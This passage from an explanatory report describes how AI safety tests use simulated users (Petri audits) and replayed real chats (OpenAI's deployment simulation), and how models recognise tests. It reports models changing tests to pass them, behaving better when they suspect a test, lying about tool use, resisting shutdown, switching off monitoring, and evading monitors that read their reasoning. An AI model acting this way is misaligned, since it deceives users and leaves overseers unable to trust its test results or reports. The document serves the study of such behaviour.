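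Even a simulator with exactly the right mix of users would seldom produce a rare, dangerous one. Zhu and colleagues generated 2,000 sessions for each version of their simulator. If one user in 10,000 were dangerous, the chance that a set of 2,000 would contain none is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%.

An accurate overall failure rate could also make the wrong chatbot look better. Suppose that chatbot A fails 3% of ordinary users and 10% of those in danger, while chatbot B fails 2.9% and 60%. If one user in 10,000 is in danger, the overall rates are about 3.00% for A and 2.91% for B. A perfectly realistic simulation would therefore rank B first, although B fails people in danger six times as often. Most of the failures that Zhu and colleagues counted were everyday ones, such as confusing wording and repeated questions, so their correlation is weak evidence about rare emergencies.

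Training data can make the problem worse. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 only on WildChat conversations that the dataset's creators had not marked as toxic. This filter suits a simulator of people who want help with essays and code, but it removes many of the hostile users a safety tester needs.

Testers therefore have to ask for dangerous users deliberately, as the clinicians did when they wrote personas for SIM-VAIL and *SAFE-Teen*. A trained simulator might make those personas sound more like real people, since UserLM-2.0 can follow an assigned goal. However, its designers tested it only on ordinary tasks. To train a simulator on conversations from people in crisis, researchers would need those people's consent and many more conversations than the 18 sets of chat logs used for *DelusionEval* contain.

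## Petri and the problem of models that recognise a test

Zhu and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell simulated users from real ones, and a chatbot under test may detect the difference too. Much of the research on this kind of evaluation awareness uses Petri, the software that ran SIM-VAIL's conversations. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025.

### How a Petri audit works

Petri's simulator, the *auditor*, plays the user and also invents the target's surroundings, including its system prompt, its tools and whatever those tools return. For example, if the target opens a folder of company emails, the auditor writes the emails.

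Each audit starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of what a researcher wants to test. In one example from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), the auditor sets up a program with a real bug and an automated test that no correction to the program could pass. The user asks a coding assistant to fix the program without changing the test. An assistant that changes the test anyway is *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the job.

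The audit then runs in five steps:

1. The auditor makes a plan, writes the system prompt and invents the tools.
2. It sends a message as the user. When the target uses a tool, the auditor writes the result.
3. If the target behaves well, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another branch. In the coding example, the assistant may ask about the impossible test, and the auditor can go back and word the request differently.
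4. The auditor ends the conversation, and a judge scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery.
5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Rewinding gives the auditor a larger attempt budget, so a failure rate from Petri depends partly on how many branches it may try.

Petri also varies more from run to run than a dynamic test with a fixed setting, because the auditor invents a new setting each time. If a researcher removes one detail to see whether it matters, many other details change too, as *Improving Petri Scheming Audits with Environment Blueprints* points out.

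### The pilot and later use

In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The seeds covered deception, flattery, encouragement of delusions, help with harmful requests, resistance to shutdown and several other behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, at about 0.15, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The four worst models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

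All the models scored below 0.03 for encouraging delusions, but most seeds gave them no opportunity to do so. A model that scored 0.5 on four seeds about delusions and zero on the other 107 would average 0.018.

Anthropic also used Petri to study whistleblowing. The auditor gave models routine office work in fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to disclose it without being asked, mostly when their instructions gave them wide freedom to act. Sometimes they did so even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar storyline more than trying to prevent harm. If so, a staged scene can produce behaviour that ordinary work would not, so testers can't assume that staging only makes models look safer.

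Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an early version to build some of its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. AISI later made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research.

In its system cards, Anthropic compares successive models using an automated behavioural audit. It calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit and describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression.

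### Clues that give a test away

Sonnet 4.5 came first in the pilot, but it tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which Anthropic says complicates the comparison. It once told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, distinguishes two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. *Environment-driven* clues are flaws in the simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that contradicts itself. *Task-driven* clues come from the scenario, such as an AI agent having unusual authority and access to secrets. Testers can remove environment-driven clues, but removing task-driven ones would often remove what they want to test.

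To reduce the clues that came from the test environment, Anthropic added a *realism classifier*, a model that checks the auditor's next action and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds, adding specific names and places, cutting language that implied a lack of oversight, and making opportunities to misbehave appear later and less obviously.

Anthropic measured the effect by auditing ten target models with two auditors and three judges. For the Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, references to a test would fall from, for example, 40% of a model's transcripts to about 21%. The two changes seem to remove mostly different clues, since their combined reduction is close to the 51% expected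 if their effects were independent.

Most targets misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among mundane material. When failures become rarer after a change like this, a tester has to check whether the target still noticed the chance to misbehave.

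These figures cover only *verbalised* awareness, where the target writes that it may be in a test. Anthropic used the same measure to refine the seeds and the classifier, so a target could still recognise a test but no longer mention it. Anthropic has no concrete evidence of how much the seeds and classifier reduce unverbalised awareness.

Differences in test awareness also make models harder to rank. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best in the January audits. Recent Claude models mentioned tests much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did, so some of Claude's lead over Gemini may come from recognising the audit.

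### The realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on what the target wrote about tests. They gave a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* of an audit is the share of such comparisons that it wins:

W = comparisons in which the judge picks the audit as real ÷ all comparisons

A rate of 0% means that the judge always identifies the audit, and 50% means that it does no better than guessing.

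The researchers ran ten audits for each of five coding tasks with an impossible test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The average win rate was 4.6% with the standard auditor. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor an indexed library of system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real use.

In its reasoning, the judge flagged the audit as "too clean" much less often, and flagged unrealistic users and artificial pressure somewhat less often. It found slightly more contradictions between tool results, probably because the auditor had a more complicated setting to track.

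Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is some evidence that noticing the staging didn't matter much in these tasks, but 50 audits per condition may be too few to detect a sizeable effect. If the true rate were 20% in both conditions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 16 percentage points.

A win rate of 32.8% means the judge still identified the audit about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues suggest a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test or real use. If that is right, making an audit somewhat more convincing may have no effect until the target is nearly certain that the user is real. The researchers repeated the experiment with an older target, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and found slightly more reward hacking in the realistic audits, but with wide error bars.

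The win rate doesn't directly measure what the target detects, either. The judge compares a complete audit with a real conversation, while the target has only an unfinished conversation and nothing to compare it to. The rate also depends on which real conversations the researchers choose. They used two sets of only 25 and 30 transcripts, and one set came entirely from the first author's coding sessions.

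#### When real users look like a test

Models can also mistake real use for a test. Sonnet 4.5 confidently classified some genuine coding sessions as tests. When it compared pairs of real transcripts, it judged harmful conversations from WildChat most likely to be tests, though Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. In about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested that they were being tested.

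A model that often mistook real conversations for tests might be as careful with a real attacker as with a simulated one, so its test results would predict its behaviour after release better than its suspicions suggest. But the models voiced suspicion only 1% of the time, which is too low to rely on, and nobody knows how often they suspected a test without saying so.

High-stakes scenarios remained easy to identify as tests even with authentic materials, because the story itself had become the main clue. In one, a coding agent learns that a new version will replace it and has the chance to block its own shutdown. This scenario's win rate against a mixed set of real conversations was close to 0% even with the library. Rewriting the seed with more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

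### Realistic messages in a staged story

A library of code helps little when the target is a chatbot talking to a person, because the user's messages make up most of the setting. A companion study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, tested whether more realistic messages would solve the problem.

The researchers gave the auditor a tool for writing messages. The auditor described a message, and a language model that had been given many real WildChat messages wrote several versions for it to choose from. The researchers tested this in five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, and ran ten audits of up to 30 turns per scenario. They compared these audits with 25 real chats by users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

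The first message became much more convincing. Its win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% that would make it indistinguishable from a real one. But the win rate of the full conversations did not improve.

The judge's reasoning again suggests why. Complaints about unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7% of transcripts, but the judge still often complained that the subject was harmful or that the story was too tidy. In one transcript, it noted that real people in a mental health crisis "rarely follow such a neat narrative arc".

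The second complaint, that the story is too tidy, is more useful to a tester. When the judge wrongly picked a real conversation as the test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely a tidy story. A harmful subject makes the judge suspicious even when the user is real, but tidiness seems to be an actual difference between audits and real chats. A tester could make the story less tidy without making the conversation less dangerous.

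That may be difficult, because these tests tend to produce tidy stories. A simulator with a hidden goal and a limit of ten turns has to pursue the goal in nearly every message. A real person in distress may mention not sleeping, ask for a pasta recipe, and return to the subject an hour later. Training a simulator to write more like real users may not fix this if it still follows a tester's plan. A tester can instead start from a real conversation, as OpenAI does when it replays users' past chats to new models.

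### Petri 3.0 and the real coding environment

Later in 2026, Anthropic announced Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that no AI company would control it. The new version separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change one without changing the other. It also connects to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines a single behaviour in more depth.

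The main addition for realism is Dish, which Meridian Labs developed with AISI. It runs the target inside the software that surrounds a released AI agent. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that this software supplies the system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. The auditor talks to the agent much as a human user would, and has fewer chances to write something that looks fake.

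In tests on coding scenarios, Dish raised the realism win rate for all five target models. Evaluation awareness and concerning behaviour hardly changed.

Researchers have also had the target model criticise the auditor's drafts and choose the most realistic one. This tripled the win rate for three of four targets and halved the evaluation awareness they expressed. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models, as expected if they had behaved better because they recognised the test. It fell slightly in GPT-5.5, perhaps because the more realistic scenarios were also less harmful. The win rates stayed below 50%, so even these audits were not fully convincing.

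### How far recognition could distort a score

A target that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would anyway. Let a be the share of test conversations in which the target recognises the test, f₁ its failure rate in those conversations, and f₂ its failure rate in the others. The measured failure rate is:

F = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

If f₁ and f₂ are equal, recognition does no damage to the score, however common it is. The worst case for a tester is a target that never fails once it recognises the test. Its failure rate when it suspects nothing is then F ÷ (1 − a). With a measured failure rate of 3%, this gives:

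| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate when the target suspects nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% |

A low failure rate is therefore much less reassuring when the target recognises nearly every test. A serious failure still deserves attention because the target did misbehave, but a researcher has to read the transcript to see whether the target was only playing along with an obvious fiction.

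A tester can't find f₁ and f₂ by sorting transcripts by whether they show signs of awareness. The most extreme scenarios are the easiest to recognise as tests, and they may also provoke more failures or more refusals than ordinary ones. A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes only whether the target believes it is being tested.

In November 2026, an outside researcher, the LessWrong user peralice, ran a small experiment of this kind (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a coding task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs began the prompt with a sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

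| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence barely affected Fable 5.1 but cut cheating by about four-fifths in its successor. A tester who concluded from Fable 5.1 that recognition was harmless would have been wrong about the next release. Likewise, Sonnet 4.5's steady rate of reward hacking in March is weak evidence about newer models, or about how any model treats a suicidal user it thinks is simulated.

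peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison uses a single task. Telling a model that it is in a benchmark also differs from letting it work this out, because the model may read the sentence as a hint to behave well. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence too, in which case the true effect of recognition would be larger than the table shows.

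The researcher's other results show how such a model could mislead a tester. On tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which at first made it look as though Anthropic had almost solved the problem. But Fable 5.2 exploited weaknesses in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark, and the researcher's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5.

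### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic and OpenAI both report more evaluation awareness in recent models. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, which suggests that counting how often a model mentions being tested misses some of its awareness. At the time, Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour, but it considered the trend worth watching.

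Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, uses a measure that covers silent awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share of transcripts at that level was:

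| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Taken literally, the figure for Mythos 5.2 means that awareness influenced a substantive choice in more than two-fifths of the audits. It doesn't show whether awareness made those choices safer or more harmful. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction, and also finds the card's wording unclear about how common the awareness is. The first criticism is fair, because readers need that estimate to know how far to adjust the audit scores.

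OpenAI's models show a similar trend, though the published evidence is thinner. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure and Anthropic's 43% come from different tests and measures, so they don't show which company's models are more aware. According to the overview of OpenAI's November card, quoted by Mowshowitz, the company found even more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

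OpenAI also studies a broader behaviour it calls *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario. OpenAI doesn't regard this as harmful in itself, but notes that a model must be able to do it to get around monitoring. It also warns that a model may stop writing this reasoning legibly during training.

Six days after publishing its card for GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI expanded the discussion of its alignment tests. It now cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. That caution applies even more to GPT-6.2 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so testers who look for signs of awareness in that reasoning may miss more of them.

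## Replaying real conversations: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Petri's developers try to make invented users and settings look real. A company whose chatbot is already in use can instead take people's conversations with the old model and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this method *deployment simulation*. In June 2026, it published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

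Deployment simulation is a static test, like OpenAI's older ones. The older tests also use real conversations, but OpenAI picked those because its models had handled them badly. Deployment simulation picks conversations at random, so they reflect ordinary use, and OpenAI can use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X.

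1. *Sample.* From recent conversations with Y, the software picks user messages at random. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, a piece called the *prefix*, and discards the rest.
2. *Regenerate.* X writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. *Audit.* An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
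4. *Estimate.* The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the judge's instructions. The judge then labels the replies, and the share that shows each behaviour is the forecast.
5. *Check.* After release, the same judge labels X's real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

For example, a user might spend eight messages planning a budget and then ask whether the chatbot has checked today's mortgage rates. The software deletes Y's answer, and X writes its own. If X's answer falsely claims that it checked the rates, the judge records a case of lying about tools.

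The last step is unusual in safety testing. A forecast of 20 bad replies per 100,000 can later be checked and found wrong, whereas a score of 0.913 with simulated users doesn't predict anything that someone could check.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate, help with violence and encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

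The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation. Because the same judge scored the forecasts and the real conversations, a close match shows that the replay was realistic but not that its labels were correct. If the judge misses subtle encouragement of a delusion, it will miss it in both sets.

### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues tested how well the replays predict whether a problem will become more or less common, which is the first thing a developer wants to know. They compared the replays with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real conversations that the company picked for difficulty. The comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content in three successive releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging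 Prompts did so in seven (54%).

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts. Counting the ties as misses is fair, since a saturated test gives developers no warning, but in the other ten cases the replays did only slightly better, with nine right to the difficult prompts' seven. Both methods were little better than guessing when the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, with the replays right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine. A developer can't know before release which changes will be large.

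The replays can correctly show whether a rate rose or fell even when the simulated rates are too low. The researchers compare one simulated rate with another, so an error that is about the same for every model mostly cancels out. For harassment, the replays gave between 29 and 39 bad replies per 100,000 for the three new models, while the real rates were between 56 and 70.

### Predicting the rate

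OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
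| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Delusions and mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted almost exactly that increase. But across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

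The researchers scored each forecast with a standard formula:

L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number of bad ones. A lower score is better. The forecasts scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

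The replays may still be useful despite this result. Under this formula, the same relative error counts about 100 times as much for a behaviour that is 100 times as common, so a few behaviours determine the result. Misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the success on lying about tools. Many rates also barely changed between the two models, so the old rates were hard to beat as predictions.

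Williams and colleagues report that the forecasts were closer than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the forecasts, because predicting no change is always wrong by at least that factor for those behaviours.

OpenAI also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across the three releases, on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have a correlation of about 0.87.

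For emotional reliance, delusions and self-harm, the subjects of OpenAI's mental health tests, GPT-5.2's old rate was closer to the real rate than the forecast was. The misses on delusions and self-harm may be due to small numbers. In about 200,000 replayed conversations, a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 is only six cases, and chance could easily have made it three or ten. Chance can't explain the miss on emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast.

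#### Changes to the forecasts

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, so that no one could quietly change them later. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The table shows these later forecasts.

After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, both of which had made the replays look better. Correcting them raised the p-value for the comparison with the old rates from 0.20 to 0.66, and for the comparison with the difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say the second result should no longer count as a confirmed prediction, even though it is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

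### Where the errors come from

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer who relied on this forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

Such an error could come from the conversations or from the software. Users may talk differently to the new model, or the replay may run the model differently from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If r(X→Y) is the rate when X answers conversations that began with Y, and r(X) is X's real rate, then:

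r(X→Y) ÷ r(X) = [r(X→Y) ÷ r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) ÷ r(X)]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic replay. Most of the largest errors came from the unrealistic replay. With a perfectly realistic one, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was replay software that differed from ChatGPT's own, and say they have since fixed this. Only the forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

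The age of the conversations also matters. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, though OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

### Finding problems nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the audit picked it up. A list of hand-written prompts would probably have missed it, because nobody had thought of it.

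This success involves one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new misbehaviour would occur at a rate above about 3 in 100,000, and an audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in that many conversations, and the researchers assumed that their audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They have little evidence for that assumption beyond calculator hacking.

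### Whether the model recognises the test

Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test, because the user's messages are real. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or a test.

| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% |

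The model's private reasoning shows the same pattern. Thoughts about possible grading or monitoring appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, compared with 0.84% to 76% in traditional tests, depending on the test.

But the traditional tests in this comparison were easy to recognise. They included competition mathematics, coding exercises and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive its developers. The detector mostly relied on their format, such as exam-style questions. None was a conversation with a simulated patient or teenager. The comparison therefore shows that replayed chats look real, but not how much more real they look than chats with a good simulated user.

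Some real chats also looked like tests, often because the user was trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant says that tool failures and unexpected file changes make models suspicious in real use as well as in replays.

#### Replaying the work of AI agents

Replay is harder when the model is an agent that can read files, run programs and send messages. The files will have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. A judge that compared these replays with the originals mistook the replay for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the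 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only versions of outside services.

In September 2026, OpenAI used this method on GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

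But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Even if Astra never misbehaved when it recognised a test, its misbehaviour rate in the other tasks would be about 0.069%, only slightly above its overall rate of 0.063% and still about half of Sol's 0.135%. Unexpressed suspicion could have a larger effect. The near-perfect match the researchers found with GPT-5.2's chats therefore may not hold for newer models or agents.

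### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private data, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two OpenAI models would do better on a given behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

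Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts from public chats were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This makes the forecasts a rough guide, but a useful one for somebody with no other data. They were much worse for six behaviours linked to agents and tools, such as claiming to work in the background. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the chats have at most two user messages and 3% are only a greeting.

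Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the chats with 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had published Petri scores. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

Results from ordinary chats and staged high-stakes scenarios agree surprisingly closely. Good behaviour in ordinary chats may predict good behaviour under pressure. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as agreeing too readily or making things up. In that case, the agreement is no evidence that either method measures the dangerous behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

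### A user who never answers back

A replay ends after one new reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded if the new model's answer was worse than the old one's. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but they were trying to predict average rates, which depend mostly on ordinary users.

The limit matters more for harms that build up gradually. Suppose the old model gently questioned a user's belief that his neighbours were spying on him, and the user dropped the subject. A new model that would have agreed with him at the second message might have left him much worse off by the twentieth. The replay can test the new model at the second message, but every later prefix comes from the calmer conversation with the old model. Emotional reliance also develops over many exchanges, which may be partly why its forecast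 was so low, though the unrealistic software could also explain the miss.

The sample leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file. Someone who is planning a crime, or who is ashamed of what they want to discuss, has a reason to use a temporary chat. The forecasts could therefore be accurate for the sampled conversations but too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

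### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample will usually miss a very rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. In a replay of 1 million, the chance of seeing it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, OpenAI would have to replay about 30 million. Yet a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would fail this way about ten times a day. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

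A developer can improve the odds by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of all conversations and the model fails in a share fᵢ of that group, the overall failure rate is:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

If all the failures in the example occur in conversations that mention a weapon, and one conversation in 1,000 does, then the failure rate among those conversations is one in 10,000. Replaying 100,000 of them would produce ten failures on average. Multiplying the failure rate in this group by the group's share of all conversations gives the overall rate of one in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of the simulation. OpenAI has since described a related tool, LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

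This only works if the developer can tell which conversations are risky and already has enough of them. No sampling method can find an attack that nobody has tried yet, or a use that becomes possible only with the new model's abilities.

### How often, and whether at all

A failure that is rare in ordinary use can still be easy to cause deliberately. Suppose that one conversation in a million comes from someone seeking help with a weapon, and that the model helps one in ten of these people. The failure rate is then one in 10 million, as in the researchers' example. A replay of 1 million conversations would contain about one attacker and probably show no failure, but a tester who played the attacker would expect to succeed within about ten attempts.

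If the developer then made the model ten times as resistant, the tester would notice, but the replay's results would almost certainly look the same. The replay also can't follow an attacker who changes tactics after a refusal, as GAO's investigators did to get their plans.

A score on hard cases does not reliably predict how often a model will fail in real use. On the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, the share of unsafe replies fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. In real use, the rate fell only slightly, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 no longer failed on the prompts OpenAI had collected, but it still failed on others from its users.

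OpenAI says deployment simulation complements red teaming rather than replaces it. The two methods can also be combined. In the weapons example, real traffic could show roughly how many people ask for such help, and a simulated attacker could show how often they would get it. Multiplying these numbers would give a better estimate of the number of failures than either method alone, provided the simulated attacker is about as skilled and persistent as the real ones.
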